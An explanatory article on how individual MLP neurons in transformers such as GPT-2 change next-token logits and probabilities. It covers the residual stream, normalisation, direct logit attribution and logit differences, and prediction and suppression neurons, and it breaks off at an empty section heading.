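# How individual neurons change a transformer's next-word probabilities

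## What is a neuron in a transformer, and where does its output go?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017, and most of a transformer's parameters are in layers of small units called neurons. At each point in the text, a neuron computes a single number, its activation, from a vector that represents the text so far. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to a running sum, from which the model eventually computes its prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, often study single neurons because each neuron's vector is fixed and anyone with the model's weights can inspect it. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a model that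 OpenAI released in 2019.

### From a token to a set of probabilities

GPT-2 and its successors are decoder-only transformers. They read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the sequence, the model predicts the next token using only the current token and those before it. We can see how by following one position, such as the word "is" at the end of "The capital of France is".

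The model starts by looking the token up in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2 the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 768 numbers, according to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at that position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks (twelve in this model), each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. "MLP" is short for multilayer perceptron, and many papers say "feed-forward layer" for the same thing. Both kinds of layer compute a vector as long as the stream itself, and the model adds it on:

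stream after block = stream before block + attention output + MLP output

The final stream is the sum of the embedding and the output of every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of the transformer around this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that the stream does no processing of its own and that the layers communicate only through it.

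Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At "is", the head compares the query with the keys at "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is" itself, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. It averages the values with these weights, and one more matrix turns the result into a vector for the stream at "is". Information about France can therefore reach the position where the model has to name a city. An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately, using the same weight matrices at every position.

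After the last block, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### The formula for one neuron

The MLP layer in GPT-2-style models has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. For a normalised input vector x, the layer computes

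MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in maps x to a longer vector, the hidden layer, usually with four times as many entries as the stream. The function f acts on each entry. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. A neuron is one entry of this hidden layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of a single neuron, number i, as

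aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ, its input weights, is row i of W_in. The dot product is large when x points in roughly the direction of wᵢ, and the bias bᵢ sets how large it has to be before the neuron becomes active. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 24 layers of 4,096 such neurons, 98,304 in all.

What happens next follows from the definition of matrix multiplication. Multiplying W_out by the list of activations gives the same result as taking each column of W_out, scaling it by the matching activation, and adding up the columns. Call column i the neuron's output weights, oᵢ. Then

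MLP(x) = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₘoₘ + b_out

The layer's output is therefore a sum with one term for each of its m neurons, plus a bias that is the same for every input. The direction oᵢ is fixed after training, so only the amount aᵢ varies from one text to another.

This view of the layer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They observed that the formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory, a 2015 design that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. In the MLP, the input weights are the keys and the output weights are the values. The only difference is that the mixing weights don't have to sum to one, as they do in the older design. To find out what the keys match, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training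 passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every neuron, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes" or passages about television shows. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which suggests that a neuron need not stand for one thing. These patterns describe only each neuron's strongest activations. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active, so the sum above had roughly 400 to 2,000 non-zero terms.

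Most recent models use a different formula. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried MLP layers in which the hidden layer is the product of two readings of the input, and so needs three weight matrices:

MLP(x) = W_out ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For one neuron this gives

aᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (wᵢ · x)

where gᵢ is the neuron's gate weights. With GELU as f the layer goes by the name GEGLU, and with Swish, the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), it is SwiGLU. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, to keep the parameter count level. Even so, on a task of filling in missing text, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.633 with GEGLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The paper has no theory of why; it credits "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in major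 model families, among them PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

The change matters for interpreting neurons because a ReLU neuron can only add its output weights to the stream, while a gated neuron can also subtract them, and its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, work through the cases. If the gate reading gᵢ · x is 2, Swish turns it into about 1.76. If the other reading, wᵢ · x, is 1.5, the activation is about 2.6 and the neuron adds its output weights. If the other reading is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6 and the neuron subtracts them. When the gate reading is −1, the Swish value is about −0.27, so the signs reverse and the effect is much weaker.

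Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both wᵢ and oᵢ does not change aᵢoᵢ, the product that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The sign of a gated activation therefore has meaning only in combination with oᵢ.

In some of the largest models, an MLP layer is a mixture of experts, meaning many smaller MLPs of which only a few run for any given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two Chinese open-weight models in which every MLP layer works this way. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them per token. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but only neurons in the experts that run contribute to it.

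### Where the output goes

The neurons in one layer all compute their activations from the same vector x, without using each other's results. A neuron can influence another neuron only through the residual stream, and so only in a later layer.

A neuron's output is also available to every later layer. The stream is a sum, so the term aᵢoᵢ is still part of it at the end, and a neuron in block 3 can act directly on block 4, block 11 and the unembedding. A later layer can cancel the term by adding its opposite, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Cancelling terms would be useful because many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. They calculate that, with four neurons per layer for every stream dimension, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Few neurons can therefore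 have a direction to themselves, and a component that reads one neuron's output will usually also read some of many others'.

Three kinds of component read the stream, where "read" means nothing more than multiplying it by a weight matrix.

- **The unembedding.** Each token's row takes its dot product with the stream, so the neuron raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. For neurons in the last MLP layer this is the only route, since no later layer exists.
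- **The input weights of later neurons.** A later neuron becomes more or less active depending on how its own input weights line up with oᵢ. In a gated MLP this can happen through the gate weights, the other input weights, or both.
- **The query, key and value weights of later attention heads.** A change to the query at "is" alters which earlier positions the head draws on. A change to the key at "France" alters how much weight later positions give to "France", and a change to the value there alters what they receive from it. Keys and values are the only way for a neuron's output to leave its own position and affect predictions further along in the text.

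Multiplying any component's output weights by a later component's input weights gives the strength of the implied connection between the two components, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

### Normalisation before every reading

None of these components reads the raw stream. The model first makes a normalised copy, which keeps the numbers in a range that is good for training, and leaves the stream itself as it was. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a stream vector r with mean μ and standard deviation s, entry j becomes

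LayerNorm(r)ⱼ = γⱼ (rⱼ − μ) / s + βⱼ

where γ and β are learned. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean was unnecessary, and proposed a version that leaves it out:

RMSNorm(r)ⱼ = γⱼ rⱼ / RMS(r), with RMS(r) = √((r₁² + … + r_d²) / d)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm.

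Most of the normalisation doesn't complicate the analysis of neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are fixed linear operations, so one can merge them, along with the constant β, into the weights that come next. The division can't be merged this way, because the divisor, s or RMS(r), depends on everything in the stream at that moment. If a neuron adds 2 to some coordinate, the next component receives 0.5 from it when the divisor is 4, but only 0.2 when the divisor is 10. The stream tends to grow with depth, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. The same write can therefore contribute much more to the next block's input than to the unembedding's.

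Some developers have begun to replace the plain sum, partly for this reason. The team behind the Kimi models lets each layer take a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream into several parallel streams, and at each layer it updates them by the rule

X_new = B X + C F(A X)

where X holds the streams as rows, A mixes them into a single input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three partly from its current input. The columns of B each sum to one, so the mixing preserves the total of what a neuron wrote across the streams, but moves it between streams that later layers weight differently. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a small model of this type with four streams and found that two of them had more influence on the predictions than the others.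 Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, they warn, and do not carry over directly.

### Why the neuron is a natural unit

The individual entries of an MLP layer's hidden vector matter because the nonlinearity f acts on each one separately, so rotating the vector before applying f can change the result. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture itself picks out the neurons as coordinates. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status. Everything that reads from or writes to the stream is a matrix, so if we rotated the stream and all those matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

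Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between verb forms, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They needed about a hundred times fewer neuron activations than coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where W_out has mixed the neurons together. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference.

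The neuron may still not be the ideal unit of analysis, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes one attempt to split such neurons into parts with one meaning each.

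## How does one neuron's activation change the probability of each word?

A neuron adds the vector aᵢoᵢ, its activation times its output weights, to the residual stream. The vector's simplest effect on the prediction is the direct effect, in which it stays in the stream until the end and the unembedding turns it into a change in every token's logit, using one dot product per token. A token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so the change in its own logit isn't enough to determine the change in its probability.

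### From activation to logit

Take a model that uses RMSNorm. Let r be the final residual stream, s its root mean square, γ the learned gain of the last normalisation, and uₜ the row of the unembedding for token t. The logit of token t is

zₜ = uₜ · (γ ⊙ r) / s

The gain and the dot product both multiply r coordinate by coordinate, so we can merge the gain into the unembedding, which researchers call folding it in. With vₜ = γ ⊙ uₜ, the formula becomes

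zₜ = (vₜ · r) / s

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean from r and adds β. The first step has the same effect on the logit as subtracting from vₜ the mean of its own entries. The second adds uₜ · β to the logit, which is the same number on every input.

Since r is a sum of the embedding, the attention outputs, the neurons' outputs and some fixed biases, its dot product with vₜ is a sum too. Neuron i's part of it is

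contribution of neuron i to token t = aᵢ (vₜ · oᵢ) / s

Suppose vₜ · oᵢ is 5 for the token " an" (in GPT-2's vocabulary, the space before a word is usually part of the token) and s is 10. Each unit of activation then adds 0.5 to the logit of " an", so an activation of 3 adds 1.5. The neuron's logit effect is the list of these dot products, one for each token in the vocabulary. This list doesn't depend on the text, although s does.

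The scale s depends on the whole of r, but on any one run it is a single number. If we record it and treat it as a constant, the logit splits exactly into contributions from the embedding, each attention head, each neuron and the biases. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, added up the contributions of all heads and MLP layers in models of three to four billion parameters, and the total matched the model's own logit to within 0.05 on each prompt.

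We divide every contribution at a given position by the same s, so s doesn't affect which of two neurons contributed more to a prediction. It does affect comparisons between a neuron's contributions on different prompts.

### Direct logit attribution

This way of splitting a logit is called direct logit attribution, and it has two main roots. One is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2. The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the stream from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the top prediction at one stage was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". The readings often make little sense in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B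 in which they were uninterpretable before layer 21.

The logit lens decodes the running total at some depth, while direct logit attribution decodes each term of the total separately. The second source of direct logit attribution is path expansion, the method Elhage and colleagues used to get such terms. They multiplied out the layers of a small transformer to write its output as a sum with one term for each path from input to logits. Their main analysis covered models without MLP layers, but they pointed out that the unembedding times the MLP's output weights gives each neuron's effect on the logits, which is "a simple linear function".

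Geva and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, divide a neuron's contribution into two factors. The first is a static score for each token, which is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the token's vector. These scores rank the vocabulary in the same order on every input. The second is a dynamic coefficient, the neuron's activation, which is the same for all tokens but changes with the input. In our example the static score of " an" is 5, or 0.5 after the division by s, and the dynamic coefficient is 3. This split lets us study the static scores without running the model. In a gated MLP the coefficient can be negative, and then the neuron lowers the tokens with the highest static scores the most.

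*Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) extended the method to single neurons in gemma-2b, a small Google model. The model correctly predicts 9 after "7+2=", and one late MLP layer favoured 9 over the other digits by far more than any other layer did. Most of that layer's 16,384 neurons were inactive. Of the most active neurons, one separated odd digits from even ones, another raised 7, and another lowered 7. None of them strongly favoured 9 by itself, but their combined contributions peaked at 9.

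A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters, because another may cancel it. When Nguyễn gave the same model "The capital city of France is", the embedding added a large amount to the logits of the candidate cities, and the first attention layer subtracted an equally large amount. A small contribution can also be the net result of large ones. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer contributed only 0.7 to the gap between two tokens' logits. Within that layer, a group of features (directions found by a separate network) related to verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but other features offset most of that amount.

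Removing a component also changes s, so the resulting change in the logit differs from the component's contribution. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this difference for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, normalised again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the change. They then fine-tuned the model to work with constants in place of the varying divisors, and the discrepancy fell to zero. The discrepancy for neurons may be larger or smaller than for heads. It is safest to use direct logit attribution to account for the logit the model produced, and to test predictions about removing a neuron by removing it.

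### From logits to probabilities

The softmax gives token t the probability

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a neuron adds the same amount c to every logit, it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), and the probabilities stay the same. A single logit therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does a single contribution. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit of " an" may raise its probability, lower it or leave it alone, depending on what it adds to the others.

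One partial remedy is to subtract the mean unembedding vector from the token's own, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does. This measures each contribution against the vocabulary average, which removes anything the neuron adds to all tokens alike. But the average gives every token equal weight, even though most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next.

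Ratios of probabilities are simpler, because the denominator cancels:

pₜ / pᵥ = exp(zₜ − zᵥ)

If a neuron adds d to the logit of token t and nothing to the logit of token v, it multiplies the odds of t against v by exp(d). A contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds, and 2 multiplies them by about seven. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that if one token's logit rises by c and the rest stay the same, the logarithm of its odds against all other tokens combined also rises by c, whatever its starting probability.

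For the probabilities themselves, let dₜ be the amount that the neuron adds to token t. The new probability is

new pₜ = pₜ exp(dₜ) / Σ pᵥ exp(dᵥ)

The denominator here is an average of exp(d) over the vocabulary, weighted by the old probabilities. A token becomes more likely only if its own factor exp(dₜ) is above that average. When all the changes are small, exp(d) is close to 1 + d, and the formula simplifies to

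change in pₜ ≈ pₜ (dₜ − d̄)

where d̄ is the probability-weighted mean of the logit changes.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, " a", " an", " the" and " some", and their logits without the neuron are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. For each unit of activation, the neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of " an" and 0.1 to each of the other three. With an activation of 3, it adds 1.5 to " an" and 0.3 to each of the others.

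| Token | Logit before | Neuron adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Small-change formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " a" | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 57.9% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| " an" | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 21.3% | 47.3% | 41.4% |
| " the" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12.9% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| " some" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.8% | 5.2% | 5.8% |

The neuron raises all four logits, but only " an" becomes more likely. The factor for " a" is exp(0.3), or 1.35. The weighted average of the factors is 2.02, because " an" has a factor of 4.48 and a 21% share of the probability. Dividing 1.35 by 2.02 gives 0.67, so " a" loses a third of its probability.

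A token becomes more likely if it gains more than its competitors do and less likely if it gains less, because every contribution changes the softmax denominator. Geva and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant, and conclude that a token with a positive score becomes more likely and a token with a negative score less likely. That doesn't always hold, as " a" shows.

We can get the result for " an" more quickly by subtracting 0.3 from every contribution, which doesn't change any probability. The neuron then adds 1.2 to " an" and 0 to every other word. The odds of " an" against everything else start at 0.27 (21.3 to 78.7). Multiplying them by exp(1.2) ≈ 3.32 gives odds of 0.90, which is a probability of 47%.

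The small-change formula gives only 41%. With d̄ = 0.56, it predicts a rise of 0.213 × (1.5 − 0.56), or about 20 percentage points, but the true rise is 26. The formula underestimates the rise because it assumes that the probability keeps responding at its initial rate, while the probability of " an" becomes more sensitive to its logit as it approaches 50%. With an activation of 0.3 instead of 3, the formula predicts 23.3% and the exact answer is 23.4%. The formula therefore works well for a single weak neuron but poorly for a strong neuron or many neurons together.

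Probabilities are also a poor unit of credit because neurons' effects on them don't add up. If four identical neurons each add 1.2 to the logit of " an" and nothing to the others, the first might raise its probability by 26 percentage points, the second by 28, the third by 16 and the fourth by 6. These differences come only from the order in which we count the neurons. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a change in probability into parts that sum to the whole change, by following the stream from one layer to the next. However, it assigns the parts to layers rather than single neurons, and a layer's part depends on what came before it.

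### Why researchers compare two logits

For these reasons, researchers usually measure the difference between two logits, typically those of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the example, the neuron raises the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" from −1 to +0.2, a contribution of 1.2. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the difference. Contributions to the difference add up just as contributions to a single logit do, and exponentiating the difference gives the odds of the first word against the second.

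In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend trusting the logit difference most when measures disagree. In one of their examples, John and Mary visit a shop, and the text stops just before naming the person John hands some milk to, so the next word should be "Mary". Some components only help the model predict that a name comes next, so they raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels their effect and leaves that of the components that favor one name over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also argue that a logit difference is closer to how the model computes its output. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it has no simple way to add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the amount it would have to contribute depends on what all the other components have contributed.

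Because contributions to a logit add up, researchers can also work out the most that any one component could account for. Gao and Gao found that no attention head in their task contributed more than 0.2 directly to the answer's logit, so a logit of 1.3 must be the sum of contributions from at least seven heads.

The choice of measure can change an experiment's findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by copying MLP outputs from one run of the model into another. The outputs at the last token of the subject's name seemed considerably more important when the effect was measured by probability rather than logit difference. Zhang and Nanda also argue that probability can miss components that work against an answer. If the answer's probability is already close to zero, these components can barely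 lower it further, but they can still lower its logit.

The logit difference also hides several things:

- **Which of the two words moved.** A difference that grows by 1.2 can mean that the right word gained or that the wrong one lost. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention which simply damages the model can look helpful, because it pulls down a wrong answer that had a high probability. They advise checking the two logits separately.
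- **Every other word.** If a neuron in the four-word example added 5 to " the" and nothing to the rest, the difference between " an" and " a" would stay at −1. Yet " a" would fall from 58% to 3% and " an" from 21% to 1%.
- **Changes in overall confidence.** A neuron that raises both words against the rest of the vocabulary makes no contribution to the difference. A neuron can also make the model more or less confident by changing the normalisation scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed.

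The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. A neuron that raises the logits of all verbs looks important when we compare a verb with a noun, but not with another verb. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for a similar reason. Logits show which components push an answer down, and probabilities help separate a change specific to the answers from one that affects the whole vocabulary.

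### Words that are already near 0% or 100%

How much a contribution changes a token's probability depends on the starting probability, p. If only that token's logit changes, by a small amount d, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)d. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table gives the exact effect of adding 1.2 to one token's logit while leaving the others unchanged.

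| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.33% | +0.2 |
| 1% | 3.2% | +2.2 |
| 21.3% | 47.3% | +26 |
| 50% | 76.9% | +27 |
| 90% | 96.8% | +6.8 |
| 99% | 99.7% | +0.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | +0.07 |

Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar range for a contribution of 2, which can add 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. A neuron can therefore have the same activation and direct effect on the logits in two texts, yet determine the next word in one and make no noticeable difference in the other.

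At the low end of the table, the token's probability more than triples, from 0.1% to 0.33%. This matters for the training loss if the token turns out to be the next one, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. At the high end, the combined probability of all the other tokens falls to less than a third, from 1% to 0.3%, but the token's own probability hardly moves, so the loss barely changes when that token is correct. Wang and colleagues calculate that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the token's logit but changes the logarithm of its probability by only 0.01.

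Wang and colleagues prefer log-odds (the logarithm of the odds against all other tokens) because log-odds are equally sensitive at both ends of the probability range. However, log-odds involve the softmax denominator, so the effects of separate components don't add up exactly. When Wang and colleagues replaced many components of Llama 2 at once, the combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

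## Which words do neurons promote, and which do they suppress?

If we sort the vocabulary by a neuron's logit effect, the words a positive activation promotes most come first and the words it suppresses most come last. Evidence from GPT-2 in 2022 suggested that neurons work mainly by promoting words, but by 2024 it was clear that many neurons in the last layers suppress them. In gated MLPs, the same neuron can promote a word in one text and suppress it in another.

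### Patterns in the top 30 tokens

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues tested whether a neuron's highest-scoring tokens make sense to a human reader. They picked ten random neurons from each layer of two models, which gave 120 from the smallest GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model in the 2020 key-value study. Graduate students looked for patterns in each neuron's top 30 tokens. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens, and could be semantic (mammals), syntactic (past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM, a group of names. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens, and another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

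People can find patterns in noise, so the students also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real neurons' vectors. In GPT-2, 37% of the real neurons' top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for the random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The true difference is probably larger, because the patterns in WikiLM's random vectors were all names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens but only 4% of the random vectors'.

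That still leaves 63% of GPT-2's top tokens without a pattern. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns, because the lists were full of rare words and word fragments with no context, and each list took 8.5 minutes on average. Some neurons may also act mainly through later layers, in which case their dot products with the unembedding reveal little about their effect on the output. And the students saw only the top of each list, so a neuron that lowers a coherent group of words could have looked meaningless.

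The students did the same for the output of whole MLP layers. Excluding stop words (very common words such as "the") and punctuation, only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, compared with 36.7% for single neurons. A layer's output adds up thousands of neurons, which hides most of their separate themes.

### Does a word win because neurons raise it or because they lower its rivals?

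A word can reach the top of the ranking because neurons promote it or because they suppress its competitors. To find out which happens, Geva and colleagues ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They used the logit lens to find the model's top-ranked word before and after each MLP layer, and looked for two kinds of event. In a saturation event, the word that the model finally predicts moves into first place and stays there. In an elimination event, the top-ranked word loses first place, and they used the layer where it fell furthest.

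For each event, they picked the ten neurons with the largest outputs, measured as the size of the activation times the length of the output weight vector. They then calculated how much each neuron added to the word's score. These contributions leave out the division by the normalisation scale, so in GPT-2 they are not yet changes in a logit. The table gives the highest, mean and lowest contribution among the ten, averaged over all events.

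| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Word takes first place for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Word loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Word takes first place for good | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Word loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

In GPT-2, the ten neurons' scores for the winning words were clearly positive overall, while their positive and negative scores for the losing words almost cancelled out. Geva and colleagues conclude that a word usually loses first place because other words gain more, and that MLP layers work mainly by promoting words.

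The evidence is weaker for WikiLM, where the mean is close to zero for both winners and losers and only the highest scores differ much. The ten neurons are only 0.24% of a layer and typically made up about 5% of the total size of its neurons' outputs, so many small negative contributions could have gone unnoticed. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers.

Even in this study, the pattern did not hold in the last few layers, where some of the ten neurons gave the leading word strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of neurons, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. Some were in the upper layers and promoted words that are unlikely in general, while others occurred throughout the model and promoted very common words. Both groups were active mostly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was easy to guess, such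 as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the neurons promoting unlikely words leave the top of the ranking unchanged once the prediction is finished.

The ten largest neurons also indicate whether the model has settled on its answer. Geva and colleagues compared the neurons active at each layer of WikiLM with those active in earlier saturation events, and stopped the computation when the two sets matched well. This skipped 20% of the layers on average and gave the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time, about as good as classifiers trained on the residual stream.

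### Switching on ten neurons

If neurons work by promotion, switching on neurons that promote harmless words should make harmful words less likely. To test this, Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes choosing ten neurons from the second half of the 24-layer GPT-2 whose top tokens included "thank", "safe", "peaceful" and "respectful". They set the activations of all ten to 3 and let the model continue 1,225 prompts known to lead to toxic text. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, rated the continuations for toxicity.

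Toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and threats from 16.4% to 6.0%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. A filter that blocked a list of banned words reduced toxic completions to 46.9%. Another method, which lowers the probability of words the model associates with toxic text, reduced them to 37.2% with a smaller rise in perplexity, to 23.9.

Geva and colleagues also switched on ten other neurons, chosen at random from those whose top tokens the classifier had rated as harmless. This reduced toxicity only to 52.7%, which suggests that the words the neurons promoted mattered, and not just the disturbance. The experiment doesn't isolate the direct effect, though, since most of the hand-picked neurons also feed into later layers. It also doesn't show what the neurons do at their normal activations, which vary from token to token.

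### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked at each neuron's effect on the logits of all tokens instead of the top 30. They searched five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting points, for universal neurons, which activate on the same inputs in every copy. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed their threshold. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers had one of three kinds of logit effect.

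A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, related set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One example raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for example tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary into two large groups, raising the logits of one and lowering those of the other. One such neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, which favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

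Three statistics are enough to find these neurons automatically. Let eₜ be the neuron's logit effect on token t, m the mean of these effects over the vocabulary, and σ their standard deviation. Then

variance = average of (eₜ − m)²

skew = average of ((eₜ − m) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((eₜ − m) / σ)⁴

Variance is large when a neuron moves many tokens by a lot. Kurtosis is large when a few tokens are far from the others, because the fourth power magnifies extreme values. Cubing keeps the sign, so skew shows whether the extreme tokens are above or below the rest. The table gives the values for idealised neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

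| Neuron | Logit effect | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +0.5 on 500 tokens, −0.5 on 500 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| No pattern | bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

All three statistics are computed from distances to the mean, so adding a constant to every logit changes neither them nor the softmax's output. A neuron that lowers the logits of 990 tokens by 1 and leaves the other ten unchanged therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as the prediction neuron in the table, and the same skew and kurtosis.

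Real logit effects are less clear-cut, so the number of neurons of each kind depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Gurnee and colleagues required a kurtosis above 10 in one comparison, while a later study of a different model, discussed below, used a cutoff of about 231. The statistics also don't show whether the extreme tokens have anything in common. To find out, someone has to look at the tokens or test them against categories such as "contains a digit".

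### Prediction neurons come before suppression neurons

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards. At the very end, the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons.

This result could have been specific to GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. In such a model, a neuron that writes a direction related to an input word will also line up with that word's row of the unembedding, whether or not it helps predict the word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with separate matrices and 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same results.

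They propose correcting Geva and colleagues' account to say that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing words. They think the model first assembles candidates and then, near the end, sharpens the distribution or makes its probabilities more accurate. This fits the negative scores that Geva and colleagues saw in the last layers. It is also compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that promotion dominates in most of the model, since the suppression neurons are concentrated at the end.

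### Why suppression neurons activate when their words are likely

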